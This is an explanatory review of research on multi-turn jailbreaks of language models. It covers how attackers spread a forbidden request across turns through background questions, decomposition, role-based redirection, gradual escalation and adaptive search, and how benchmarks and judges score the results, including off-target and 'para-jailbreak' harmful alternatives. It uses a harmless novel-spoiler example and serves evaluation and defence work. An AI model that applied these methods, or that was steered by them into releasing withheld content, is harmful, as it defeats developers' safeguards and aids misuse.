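# Attack diversity and off-target harmful responses in multi-turn jailbreaks

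## What a multi-turn jailbreak is

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its developer meant it to withhold. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the input is a conversation in which the attacker spreads a forbidden request over several messages, so that no single message looks like the request. The model then produces, either in pieces or at the end of the conversation, content it would have refused to provide if asked directly. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes safety-aligned models as still vulnerable to jailbreaks.

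The refusals an attacker must get round come from safety training. A model that has only learned to predict text will answer a dangerous question about as readily as a harmless one. Developers train it further, often by collecting pairs of replies, marking the better one in each pair and adjusting the model to favour such replies. When the question is dangerous, the better reply is a refusal. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) calls the result a "refusal mechanism", by which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it. Many companies also add separate filters that check the input or the output. Refusal works well against plain requests. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of test sets, reports that the aligned models of 2023 refused them nearly every time.

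A harmless example can show the structure of the attack. Suppose a publisher runs an assistant that chats with readers about a forthcoming novel. The assistant has the whole manuscript and strict instructions not to reveal the ending. (This restriction comes from an instruction rather than from training, but the attacks take the same form.) If a reader asks "How does the novel end?", the assistant refuses to answer.

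A single-turn jailbreak disguises a harmful request in one message, for example by translating it into another language or putting it inside a piece of code. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a search for one prompt. The attack succeeds if a judge, given the model's reply and the attacker's goal, returns "true". A multi-turn jailbreak uses a sequence of messages, and the later ones can build on the assistant's earlier replies. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 such methods, requires at least two attacker messages with a reply to each, though it also includes attacks that coordinate several separate conversations. It excludes single prompts that contain an invented dialogue, in which the victim model wrote none of the replies.

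The measured benefit of extra turns depends on the comparison. *MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested requests from the HarmBench test set on five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with GPT-4o as judge. On average, the bare question succeeded for 3.1% of requests and the multi-turn attack for 37.8%. This twelvefold difference can't be credited to conversation alone, because the multi-turn attack also searched through alternative conversations for each request, and a bare question is about the weakest possible baseline. On the same requests and models, an older single-message attack that disguises the request as code averaged about 38%, and one that switches languages averaged about 51%. A further test shows the contribution of conversation more clearly. When Yan and colleagues placed their own turns before those disguised messages, both averages rose to between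 64% and 65%. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the differences between attacks are more useful than the absolute success rates.

### The loop of attacker, victim and judge

A multi-turn jailbreak involves an attacker, a victim and a judge. The attacker writes the messages and may be a person, a fixed script or another language model. The victim is the model under test. The judge, usually also a language model, decides whether the attack has succeeded. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) breaks five published attacks into components and shows that one loop can express them all. The target request, *x*, is what the attacker ultimately wants; in the novel example, *x* is "Tell me how it ends." Turn *t* runs as follows.

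1. The attacker chooses an attack action, which is a kind of move such as asking for background, and writes a message qₜ that carries it out. A strategy for the whole conversation guides the choice. Some attackers write every message in advance, while others wait for each reply before writing the next.
2. The victim answers with a reply rₜ. It reads the new message together with the history Hₜ₋₁, which holds all earlier messages and replies. In symbols, rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁), where M is the victim. The new message and reply then join the history, which becomes Hₜ.
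3. The judge holds the reply against the target request and returns a score, eₜ = E(rₜ, *x*). Some judges read the whole history instead of the latest reply.
4. The attacker decides what to do with the score: continue to the next turn, rewrite the current message and retry, go back to an earlier turn and restart, or stop.

Li and colleagues add a stopping rule. The attack succeeds at the first turn where the score reaches a fixed threshold, and it fails if no score reaches the threshold within the turn limit.

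Step 2 distinguishes a multi-turn jailbreak from a series of unrelated questions. The victim interprets each message in light of the earlier ones, so a question it would have refused at the start may seem like a natural next step at turn five. Early replies need not contain anything harmful. Zhang and colleagues point out that many attackers use them only to set up a context or make the victim more cooperative, and that many safety mechanisms are most reliable when a single message states the harmful purpose openly.

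Implementations differ at step 3. After each turn, Yan and colleagues ask the victim the original question again, with the conversation so far as context, and score that answer instead of the reply to the attacker's latest message. They leave this check out of the conversation history. In the novel example, they would ask "How does it end?" after every exchange and see whether the assistant still refuses. An unsafe reply to one of the attacker's messages does not count as a success unless the assistant also says something unsafe when asked the original question.

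The judge's score measures the outcome, and the attacker often also uses it to decide what to try next. An attacker that optimises for a judge's score can end up exploiting that judge's errors, and Mazeika and colleagues criticise several earlier studies for reporting results on the same measure their attacks had optimised. For this reason, Chao and colleagues forbid attacks submitted to their benchmark from using its official judge. Unlike a safety monitor in a deployed product, the judge is given *x*. The publisher's monitoring software has only a reader's conversation about a book to go on.

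### Attack success rate

Each run of the loop ends in success or failure, and the attack success rate (ASR) adds up the results over a test set:

ASR = (target requests for which the judge finds a success) ÷ (all target requests tried)

Zhang and colleagues try 159 requests, so each success adds about 0.6 percentage points to the attack success rate (ASR). If the attacker gets several attempts at each request and one success is enough, the rate is called ASR@k, where k is the number of attempts.

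ASR can be calculated per request or per conversation. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates it per attacking conversation, and its test set has about four conversations for each request. If an attacker writes four conversations for one request and one succeeds, ASR is 100% per request and 25% per conversation. ASR can also depend on the maximum reply length. Mazeika and colleagues found that this length changed ASR by up to 30% under the phrase-matching judges of the time, and they fixed it at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). JailbreakBench limits the victim's replies to 150 tokens by default, so a long answer that becomes harmful only near its end could be judged safe.

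### The usual test sets

Most of the target requests come from three public lists. Each item is a short instruction to do something a model should refuse, such as helping with a crime or writing disinformation. The items contain no attack, so the attacker has to supply the conversation.

Zou and colleagues released AdvBench, the oldest of these benchmarks, with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). The paper describes 500 harmful behaviours written as instructions, and counts an attack as successful if the model makes "a reasonable attempt" at the behaviour. *SEMA* (2026), a paper on multi-turn attacks, notes that the public file has 520 items, and *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), a survey, attributes the difference to later updates. Many of the items duplicate one another, which is one reason *Graph of Attacks* (2025) uses a selection of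 50, as several earlier attack papers do. With 50 items, the result of a single request changes the attack success rate by two percentage points.

HarmBench is larger and more mixed. Its 510 behaviours comprise 200 standard ones (much like AdvBench's), 100 requests for copyrighted text, 100 requests with a passage of context, and 110 with an image. Few multi-turn studies use them all. Zhang and colleagues use 159 of the standard behaviours, and *SEMA* also uses only standard ones, while *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) uses all 400 text behaviours. Two papers that report an ASR "on HarmBench" may therefore have used quite different kinds of request.

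JailbreakBench has 100 misuse behaviours in ten categories. Each comes with a short name, the request, the opening words of a compliant answer, a category and a source. For the novel, the request would be "Tell me how the novel ends", the compliant opening "Here is how the novel ends", and the category something like "plot secrets". Chao and colleagues also pair every misuse behaviour with a benign one on the same topic, to catch models that refuse too much. For example, the publisher's assistant should be willing to discuss the ending of the author's previous book. JailbreakBench takes 18% of its misuse behaviours from AdvBench and another 27% from HarmBench and a competition that preceded it, so agreement between results on JailbreakBench, AdvBench and HarmBench is weaker confirmation than it would be if the lists were independent.

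Some test sets contain whole conversations instead of bare requests. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) used expert human attackers because researchers had tested defences mainly against single-turn attacks, and it released 537 of their conversations, containing 2,912 messages. Song and colleagues used language models to help generate 10,389 conversations for 2,665 distinct requests. Both collections include only conversations that had already succeeded against some victim model. An ASR on them therefore measures how well these conversations transfer to a new model, not how often an attacker who starts from *x* and adapts would succeed.

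### Four outcomes for one request

Suppose the publisher has also told its assistant to keep quiet about the plot twists before the ending and about the author's fee. A reader who wants the ending chats with it for six turns. The last reply might be any of these:

| The assistant's last reply | Gives away something forbidden? | Answers *x*? |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals that the narrator burns the will and leaves the country | Yes | Yes |
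| Keeps the ending back, but reveals that the narrator invented her brother | Yes | No |
| Says nothing of the plot, but reveals what the publisher paid the author | Yes | No |
| Recommends the author's earlier novels | No | No |

The invented brother and the author's fee are both off-target harmful responses, because each contains forbidden content but doesn't do what the reader asked. A reader who learns that the brother never existed may still be able to work out much of the ending, whereas knowing the fee doesn't help with *x* at all.

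The ASR depends on the judge. If the four replies came from four conversations, a judge that checks only for forbidden material would count three successes, an ASR of 75%, while one that checks whether the reply answers *x* would count one, an ASR of 25%. Mazeika and colleagues recognized part of this problem early and devised a qualifying test for judges. It included replies that were harmful in some unrelated way, random harmless paragraphs, and replies that refuse first and comply afterwards. Many of the judges then in use did badly on it.

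Anyone who tests or defends a model faces two questions. The first is what variety in the attack actions contributes. Yan and colleagues argue that language-model attackers follow similar paths and so miss weaknesses, which would make variety valuable in itself. Zhang and colleagues found that repeated runs of one fixed strategy could rival a prepared pool of different ones, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from repeated attempts. The second question is how to count harmful output that doesn't answer the request. Counting the invented brother as a success overstates what the reader obtained, but counting it as a failure hides a leak that the publisher would want to know about.

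An attacker with more kinds of moves also has more ways to drift from *x*. Song and colleagues met this problem when they generated their conversations. Their judges receive the attacker's messages and the victim's reply but not the original request, so the researchers added a separate check and discarded any conversation whose meaning was too far from that request.

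## How a sequence of questions draws out withheld content

Earlier turns can change a model's answer to the same question in several ways. The model's replies can supply material for the answer, as when the publisher's assistant has already described the narrator's debts, the family quarrel and the terms of the will before it is asked about the ending. Early turns also affect how a later question is interpreted. After a discussion of how novelists write about inheritance, a question about the will looks like literary talk. Finally, early turns make the target request look like a continuation of the conversation. Li and colleagues describe later requests as inheriting the apparent legitimacy of earlier ones, and connect this to known tendencies of language models, such as giving extra weight to recent text and staying consistent with what they have already said.

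Yan and colleagues' attack, MUSE, shows the effect fairly directly because its scoring rule evaluates the answer to the original question. On HarmBench, the gain varied widely between models. Success rose from 4.5% to 78.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 0.5% to 6.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On JailbreakBench, with the same five models and judge, the average success rate rose from 1.4% to 28.6%.

*TROJail* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on automated attackers, scored the harmfulness of each reply in a sample of successful attacks and found that it rose sharply only at the last turn. This fits Zhang and colleagues' remark that early turns are often only preparation.

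### Background, parts and a different purpose

Yan and colleagues base the attack actions in MUSE on frame semantics, the linguistic theory that understanding a word calls up a network of related ideas. The word "will", for instance, calls up heirs, lawyers, property and a death. MUSE treats the target request as one point in such a network and gives the attacker three kinds of action for moving between points.

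In *expansion*, the attacker asks for background on people, things, concepts and properties connected with the target. A reader who wants the novel's ending might ask who the main characters are, what sort of house the family owns, and what a will can legally do. None of these questions is about the ending, but the answers introduce the people and objects involved in it.

*Decomposition* splits the target into parts, using relations such as part and whole, general and particular, or before and after. The reader might ask whether the will still exists in the last chapter, who owns the house by then, and which country the narrator is in on the final page. Each question looks minor, but together the answers reveal the ending. If the assistant then refused to answer "How does it end?", MUSE would still record a failure, even though the reader already knows the ending.

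*Redirection* changes the stated purpose by placing the request in a scenario or giving the person asking a professional role. The reader might say she is translating the book and needs to know whether the last chapter should sound mournful or hopeful. She still wants the same information, but the request now resembles an ordinary part of someone's job, so a model trained to be useful to professionals may be more likely to help.

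### How the search picks its next question

With only three kinds of action, a five-turn conversation can follow 3⁵ = 243 different sequences, and each kind includes many possible questions. Feedback is also scarce, since an early question may matter only because of what it makes possible later. Yan and colleagues say that attackers without guidance at each step tend to keep rephrasing the same request.

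MUSE handles this with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. Each point in the tree is a state of the conversation, and each branch is an action the attacker could take next. In each of many conversations, the search follows the most promising branches it has already explored, adds a new turn, and continues until the attack succeeds or the turns run out. It then passes the result back to every action along the path. A harmless question about the main characters thus gets credit if the conversation it opened eventually revealed the ending.

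The search scores each action by adding the share of earlier conversations through that action that succeeded to a bonus for being little tried. The bonus shrinks each time the search uses the action. The search then picks the action with the highest score.

Suppose that, at some point in the conversation about the novel, background questions have led to success in four conversations out of ten, while a change of purpose has failed in its only try. If the bonus has a weight of 1, the totals are about 0.89 for background questions and 1.55 for the change of purpose. The search therefore tries the change of purpose again, since one failure is weak evidence. The bonus shrinks with each further failure, and after the fourth failure the search returns to background questions. A heavier weight on the bonus would keep it exploring for longer.

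### Escalation, association and small steps

Other multi-turn attacks take different routes to the target. Crescendo begins with a harmless question and makes each later one a little more pointed, building on the conversation so far. The reader might ask about family sagas in general, then about this family, then about the last third of the book, and then about its final scene.

Foot-in-the-Door is named after the idea in psychology that someone who has agreed to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the attack starts with a harmless version of the target request and moves through intermediate versions, each closer in meaning to the target. For the novel, the attacker might ask how stories about disputed wills usually end, then how such a story could end with this cast, then how this one does end. If the model refuses, the attack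 can insert a smaller step. Crescendo also escalates, but Foot-in-the-Door relies more explicitly on the model having agreed to earlier requests.

In *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) describe ActorBreaker, an attack that starts with questions about people and things connected with the forbidden subject. They borrow the idea from the sociologist Bruno Latour, who gave objects and institutions the same standing as people in a network of influences. Their six types of "actor" cover whoever or whatever creates the harmful thing, carries it out, distributes it, receives it, makes it easier or regulates it. For the novel, the reader might start with the real court case that inspired the plot, or with the critics who received early copies. The reader could ask who those critics were, then what they admired, then what they thought of the last chapter.

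Ren and colleagues attribute the success of this approach to a gap between two stages of training. During pre-training, a model learns many associations between harmful subjects and ordinary ones. Safety training then teaches it to refuse harmful requests, but covers few of the related innocent questions. Success also varied with the starting point of the conversation. On HarmBench with GPT-4o as the target, conversations that began from a distributor succeeded for 52% of requests, compared with 32% for those that began from a regulator. Regulators were also the weakest starting point on two of the other three models tested.

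Estimates of ActorBreaker's overall success rate vary widely. Ren and colleagues report 84.5% against GPT-4o on HarmBench, with up to three conversations per request. Zhang and colleagues, who allowed five, measured 64.8%, and Yan and colleagues measured 19.5% for the same attack under its earlier name, ActorAttack. The papers differed in their scoring scales, the number of conversations allowed, and the selection of requests. All three used GPT-4o as the judge, so the choice of judge model cannot explain the spread.

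### Questions planned in advance and questions that adapt

Zhang and colleagues class Foot-in-the-Door and ActorBreaker as attacks with questions planned in advance, and Crescendo as one that generates each question from the conversation so far. MUSE also generates its questions this way.

When the questions are planned in advance, the attacker has to guess how the victim will reply. In ActorBreaker, the attacker model writes both sides of the conversation, then sends only the questions to the real victim. Ren and colleagues reason that models trained on similar data will answer similar questions in similar ways, so the invented replies should be close enough to the real ones. If they differ too much, an optional step abandons the conversation when the victim does not know the answer and softens the question when the victim refuses it.

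A fixed list of questions can stop making sense partway through. In the novel example, the third question might ask who attends the funeral just after the assistant has said that nobody dies. An adaptive reader would notice the assistant mention an empty house and ask why it is empty. Fixed lists are practical for testing, however, because a tester can send identical questions to several models. An adaptive attack sends different messages to each model, so it imitates a determined person better but tests the models less uniformly.

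Li and colleagues compared three versions of X-Teaming, an attack in which several language-model agents normally plan, write and revise the messages. The first version followed a single fixed plan. The second chose from a pool of plans by their scores. In the third, a language model read the whole conversation and decided what to do next. All three had seven turns and the same number of retries, and GPT-4o judged the replies to 100 JailbreakBench requests.

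Against GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 54% of the time with a fixed plan, 64% with plans chosen from a pool by score, and 82% with a model that reads the conversation. Against Gemini 3.1 Flash, the rates were 27%, 34% and 47%, and the order was the same on the two other target models. The first gain isn't purely due to adaptation, because the scored pool also gave the attacker more plans. The second gain is better evidence for adaptation, since both versions had a pool of plans, and it was the larger gain on three of the four target models.

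### Which part of an attack does the work

Attacks differ in so many ways at once that a higher success rate does not reveal its own cause. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide each attack into five parts:

- the strategy, or overall plan for the conversation;
- prompt generation, which writes each new message;
- the evaluation function, or judge;
- prompt refinement, which rewrites a message that has failed;
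- flow control, which decides what to do after each reply.

They then built new attacks by swapping components between existing ones. They started with Crescendo, replaced its prompt generation with that of each of four other attacks, and kept the best version. They then did the same for refinement, and after that for flow control. GPT-4o was the victim model throughout. Each version could use at most five turns, 20 exchanges with the victim model and three retries per turn.

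Prompt generation accounted for most of the variation. Crescendo's prompt generation was the strongest, and replacing it substantially lowered the success rate. The choice of refinement and flow control had a more moderate effect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Crescendo and X-Teaming benefit from writing each message in response to the model's last reply, which fits Li and colleagues' result.

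In this finding, "prompt generation" includes the route through the conversation as well as the wording, because the researchers did not swap the strategy separately. ActorBreaker's message writer still worked from an actor, and X-Teaming's from one of its prepared strategies. To make the parts fit together, the researchers also limited these writers to one actor or one strategy per request, which may have put attacks that depend on having several at a disadvantage.

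A later test in the same paper suggests that the ranking of components is less clear-cut on other models. Zhang and colleagues combined Crescendo's prompt generation with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control, then tested the hybrid and the two original attacks against 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The hybrid beat both original attacks on 19 models, but plain Crescendo did better on the two Claude models.

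The hybrid differs from X-Teaming only in prompt generation, and from Crescendo only in refinement and flow control, so the published results allow a rough comparison of these parts' effects. Averaged over the 21 models, changing prompt generation raised success by about 20 percentage points, while changing refinement and flow control together raised it by about 16. On GPT-4o, the only model attacked in the original experiment that swapped parts, the gains were about 3 and 6 points. These figures compare only two prompt-generation methods, and X-Teaming's was one of the better ones. They still suggest that what an attacker does after a refusal can matter nearly as much as how it writes its questions.

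### Organised questions against length and repetition

Li and colleagues tested whether a planned conversation works because of the content and order of its questions or because of its length, which gives the victim model more chances to give a harmful response. Any long conversation might weaken a model's refusals, or any request might get through if someone asks often enough.

One experiment tested the effect of the number of queries on four victim models from 2024, using 100 requests from JailbreakBench and GPT-4o as judge. It compared asking each request once, allowing up to ten reworded retries, and building up to the request using Foot-in-the-Door with a limit of ten turns. Retrying helped a little, but building up to the request helped far more. The success rates averaged about 24%, 27% and 73% across the four models, and were 12%, 18% and 71% against GPT-4o alone.

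The experiment rules out persistence alone as the explanation, but the two methods also create different contexts. Retries leave a series of refusals in the conversation, while Foot-in-the-Door leaves mostly cooperative answers, and a model that tends to stay consistent may be less likely to reverse a refusal. The absolute rates also depend on the set-up. Yan and colleagues recorded a rate of only 1% for a single direct question to GPT-4o on the same benchmark.

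A second experiment held the number of turns constant. Li and colleagues used an attack called MRCJ, which asks a series of preliminary questions before the target request. Each question is labeled by how openly malicious it is. The researchers ordered the questions from least to most malicious, put them in an irregular order, or reused only mild ones. They used 50 AdvBench requests as targets and GPT-4o again as the judge.

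| Victim | Rising order | Mild questions repeated | Irregular order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the way the questions are organised matters, not only the amount of context. The evidence is strongest for Llama-3, where rising order beat both alternatives by at least 34 points. But on both Vicuna models, repeating mild questions worked as well as escalating, and on Qwen2 the difference was two requests out of 50. On Mistral, the order made no difference. A conversation on a related subject may be enough for models that are easy to manipulate, while careful escalation matters more for models that are harder to manipulate.

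The best pace of escalation also varied by model. Li and colleagues tested different ways of spreading the increase in malice across the conversation, keeping the number of steps and the final level of malice the same. Even steps gave the highest average final success rate across the seven models, at 90%. But on Llama-3, even steps reached only 68%, while a schedule that rose slowly at first and steeply at the end reached 96%. Testing with only one schedule can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

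### When an intermediate message goes too far

The low scores for irregular order on the Vicuna models suggest that an openly harmful question can make an attack less effective if it comes too early. To test this directly, Xiong and colleagues sorted a set of messages into six levels of harmfulness, based on the score of the reply each one drew when sent alone. The top level held messages that the victim model refused outright. They then inserted messages from each level at the start or midpoint of existing multi-turn attacks, left the other messages unchanged, and compared the harmfulness of the final reply with that of the original conversations.

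As the inserted message became more harmful, the final score first rose above its original level, then dropped sharply to well below it. Xiong and colleagues call this an over-harm effect, in which a moderately pointed message moves the conversation forward but an openly harmful one triggers a refusal and makes later turns less effective. In the novel example, asking about the mood of the last chapter might help the reader, but asking outright in turn two whether the narrator destroys the will could make the assistant more likely to refuse for the rest of the conversation.

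This result follows partly from how the researchers defined the levels. The top level consists of messages that the victim refuses, so inserting one almost guarantees a refusal mid-conversation. The experiment also shows that the damage lasts until the final reply. However, the researchers left the later messages unchanged, so the attacker had no chance to recover. An attacker that can rewrite a refused message or return to an earlier turn might lose much less.

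Training provides a second piece of evidence. When Xiong and colleagues added a training signal that gave no credit for refused messages, their attacker's average success rate against Gemma-2-9B on three test sets rose from 65.4% to 75.5%, as judged by the HarmBench classifier with three attempts per request. The signal also rewarded intermediate messages that drew harmful replies, so avoiding refusals may explain only some of the improvement.

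## Why a reply can be harmful without answering the request

A response can be harmful but off-target because the attacker's questions drift from the target request, because the victim answers only part of it, or because the victim refuses it and then offers a harmful substitute. The cause matters for fixing the problem, since drifting questions are a weakness in the attack, while partial answers and harmful substitutes are failures of the victim.

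### Intent drift

*SEMA* defines intent drift as a gradual shift away from the original harmful aim and into benign, irrelevant or incoherent topics. Suppose the reader who wants the novel's ending asks how families quarrel over wills. The assistant mentions a point of inheritance law, the reader follows it up, and the conversation finishes with how courts treat a lost will, without the assistant revealing the ending. A small digression can make the victim model less likely to refuse, but a large one defeats the attack even without a refusal.

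A conversation that drifts from the original request can end in harmless material, as all the examples in *SEMA* do. The reply is harmful but off-target only if the drifting questions lead the victim model to produce something else it should withhold. Xiong and colleagues note that failed conversations may shift to irrelevant harmful content or become entirely harmless.

Papers disagree somewhat about what causes drift. *SEMA* attributes it to writing each question from the victim's last reply, since one mild deflection early on can make every later question harmless. Its own attacker therefore writes all its questions before it sees any reply. *Multi-turn Jailbreaking via Global Refinement and Active Fabrication* (Tang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) attributes drift to revising only the next question. Its attacker reconsiders all the remaining questions after each reply and checks that the last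 one still concerns the target. Li and colleagues' result, in which an attacker that read the whole conversation beat one with a fixed plan, fits this second view better. An attacker that keeps track of the target seems able to use the victim's replies without drifting.

Drift can make an attack look far more successful than it is. Tang and colleagues ran Crescendo on HarmBench requests against six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, 96.7% of the final replies contained no refusal phrase, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave only 8.9% a 5 on a scale of 1 to 5, the only score the researchers counted as a success. In one example, the request was for a way round a legal age limit, and the reply described the penalties for breaking it. Drift doesn't explain the whole gap, because replies that answered half the request also scored below 5.

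The amount of drift also depends on the set-up. When *SEMA* tested ActorBreaker against GPT-oss-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, 88.3% of the AdvBench conversations ended without a refusal phrase, but a language-model judge accepted only 6.5% and the HarmBench classifier 19.2%. The gap was much smaller when Tang and colleagues tested the same attack, under an older name, on their six models, where 90.2% of replies contained no refusal phrase and 66.3% got full marks.

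A training experiment in *SEMA* gives more direct evidence of the cause. The attacker's reward normally depends partly on whether the final reply matches the original aim. Without that part of the reward, average success on AdvBench against three victims fell from 67.5% to 50.4%, according to the language-model judge, while refusals became rarer. When the reward depended only on avoiding refusals, the attacker learned to ask for harmless things, such as help with writing algorithms. The victims never refused, and no attack succeeded. An attacker trained only to avoid refusals will drift from the original aim, because asking harmless questions is the easiest way to avoid them.

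Xiong and colleagues measured relevance turn by turn. They converted the target request *x* and each reply rₜ into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity between them:

relevanceₜ = cos(e(*x*), e(rₜ))

Relevance is higher when the two texts are closer in meaning. The conversations came from Siren, an existing automated attacker, and involved four open models with seven to nine billion parameters. Relevance rose steadily from turn to turn in successful conversations but not in failed ones. Harmfulness rose sharply only at the last turn, so relevance is an earlier sign of whether a conversation is moving toward its target.

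Some of this rise is unavoidable because a final reply can't succeed unless it is about the request, so the informative part is the steady rise over the earlier turns. Embeddings also capture subject matter better than usefulness. A review that praises the style of the last chapter may score well against "How does the novel end?" without revealing the ending. Xiong and colleagues also found lower final relevance in longer conversations, which they attributed to the extra content, so a fixed relevance cut-off wouldn't work for conversations of every length.

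The training results suggest that staying on target helps an attacker modestly. Against Gemma-2-9B, a reward for rising relevance increased average success by five points, about half the gain from the signal that gave no credit for refused messages. When the attacker already had that signal, the relevance reward added only about two points.

### Partial compliance

In partial compliance, the attacker's question stays on target but the victim gives only part of the answer. If asked how the novel ends, the assistant might reveal that the house passes to a cousin but refuse to say what the narrator does. Attackers who split a request into parts aim for this result, but it can also happen when a victim gives an outline without the details.

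Whether a partial answer counts as a failure depends on what it contains and which rule applies. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI policy that deliberately permits some partial answers, depending on whether they would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. The policy can allow a broad overview of commonly known methods, but not actionable instructions, troubleshooting or targeted support. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), a paper on multi-turn jailbreaks, includes a stricter rule. Its instructions for rewriting harmful replies as safe ones forbid partial compliance altogether and allow only alternatives that are "defensive, lawful, and non-operational".

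Both rules take the user's purpose into account. The rewriting instructions deal with turns that may have a harmful purpose, and OpenAI's policy requires a refusal when the user states a clear intent to do harm, even if the information is general. The rules differ mainly over requests whose purpose is unclear, and a multi-turn attacker tries to make the purpose of every request seem unclear.

When an attacker uses decomposition, each partial answer might pass a rule applied to it alone, even though the answers together fulfil the request. Published success rates rarely show how often this happens. Tang and colleagues, for example, report only the share of replies with full marks, so their figures don't separate partial answers from drift.

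### Safe completion

A victim model can produce a harmful substitute only if it offers something besides a refusal. Developers have been moving away from bare refusals, partly because refusal training teaches a model to judge the request instead of the answer. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this weakness by requesting the same technical information about pyrotechnics in two wordings. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to refuse, fully answered the neutral wording but rejected the blunter one.

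Safe completion trains a model to give the most helpful answer that is safe. OpenAI used it for GPT-5. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers that take one of three forms:

- a direct answer, when the request is harmless;
- a high-level answer without operational detail, when the policy restricts the subject but does not forbid it;
- a refusal with a short reason and a constructive alternative, when the model can't safely meet even part of the request.

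The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and receives a reward for each. One grader scores safety, *s*, from 0 for a severe violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance. Another scores helpfulness, *h*, also from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

A model can be rewarded with a high helpfulness score for doing what the user asked. When that would violate the policy, it can still earn a high score by explaining its refusal well and offering relevant alternatives.

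Some invented scores for the novel illustrate this. If the assistant reveals the ending, *h* may be 1, but *s* is 0 and so is the reward. A bare refusal with *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1 gets a reward of 0.1, while a refusal that also recommends the novelist's earlier books, with *h* = 0.5 and *s* = 1, gets 0.5. The assistant might instead refuse to reveal the ending but mention that the narrator invented her brother, in a reply that scores 0.8 for helpfulness. The reward is 0 if the safety grader treats this disclosure as severe, but 0.56 if the grader treats it as borderline and gives 0.7, which is higher than the reward for the harmless recommendation. If the grader misses the disclosure, the reward is 0.8. Yuan and colleagues do not report that training went wrong in this way. But because the formula rewards useful alternatives, it depends on a safety grader that can recognise harmful ones.

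*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that changes what a model says when it refuses, without changing which requests it refuses. The reply gives an explanation and offers a constructive alternative, which still has to be safe.

### Para-jailbreaking

*Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception* (Wang, Sycara and Xie, 2026) calls a reply para-jailbreaking when it avoids a harmful direct answer but offers an alternative containing harmful information related to the request. The paper's attack, iDecep, keeps up one harmless-looking purpose throughout a conversation while asking questions close to the target.

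They divide each reply *y* into a direct answer, which may be a refusal, and an alternative, which may be empty. A judge J gives 1 to a part that contains harmful content with respect to the target request *x*, and 0 to a part that does not. The whole reply takes the higher of the two scores:

J(*y*, *x*) = max{ J(*y*_direct, *x*), J(*y*_alt, *x*) }

A harmful reply therefore belongs to one of two groups. Either the direct answer is harmful, or the direct answer is safe and the alternative is harmful. For a whole conversation, Wang and colleagues write:

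P(success) = P(direct) + P(para)

A request counts as a direct success if the direct answer was harmful at some turn. It counts as a para success if an alternative was harmful at some turn and no direct answer had been harmful up to that point. A request can meet both definitions, for example if an alternative is harmful at turn two and the direct answer is harmful at turn four. The two rates therefore add up to the total success rate only if the conversation stops at the first success or each request goes into one group. They always add up in the published results, so each request evidently went into one group.

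The main experiments used 100 AdvBench requests, ten from each of ten categories, and 100 from ClearHarm, a test set from which the researchers took 25 requests each on chemical, biological, nuclear and cybersecurity subjects. A separate judge model scored the replies after each conversation, though the paper's main text does not name it. These are the AdvBench results with Qwen-Plus as the attacker, reported by Wang and colleagues, with a last column worked out from their figures:

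| Victim | Total success | Direct | Para | Para, as a share of requests without direct success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63% | 12% | 51% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 25% | 34% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 98% | 0% | 0% |

For GPT-5, a judge that counted only direct answers would have reported a 12% success rate and missed four-fifths of the successes. Results on ClearHarm were similar. GPT-5's total was again 63% (11% direct, 52% para), and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 53% (21% direct, 32% para). With only 100 requests, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points. Newer models have since replaced all four victim models.

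Earlier evaluations could easily have missed such replies. For example, the judge instructions in *ASGuard* (2025) count a reply that "provides an alternative suggestion" as not jailbroken. Mazeika and colleagues had already tested judges on replies that were harmful in some unrelated way, so the general problem was not quite as unnoticed as Wang and colleagues suggest. Wang and colleagues add a name for one route to harm and measure how often it occurs.

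### What GPT-4o's zero means

The table doesn't show that GPT-4o offers only safe alternatives, because a conversation can't add to the para rate once it has produced a harmful direct answer. GPT-4o gave such an answer for 96 of the 100 requests, so a harmful alternative could have counted for at most four.

Weaker attacks get fewer harmful direct answers, which leaves more cases to examine. In the same study, Crescendo with the Qwen-Plus attacker drew a harmful direct answer from GPT-4o for 43 AdvBench requests. The other 57 produced no para successes. GPT-4o's refusals may seldom have come with an alternative, its alternatives may have been harmless, or those conversations may have drifted too far from the target to produce anything useful. The published rates are compatible with all three explanations.

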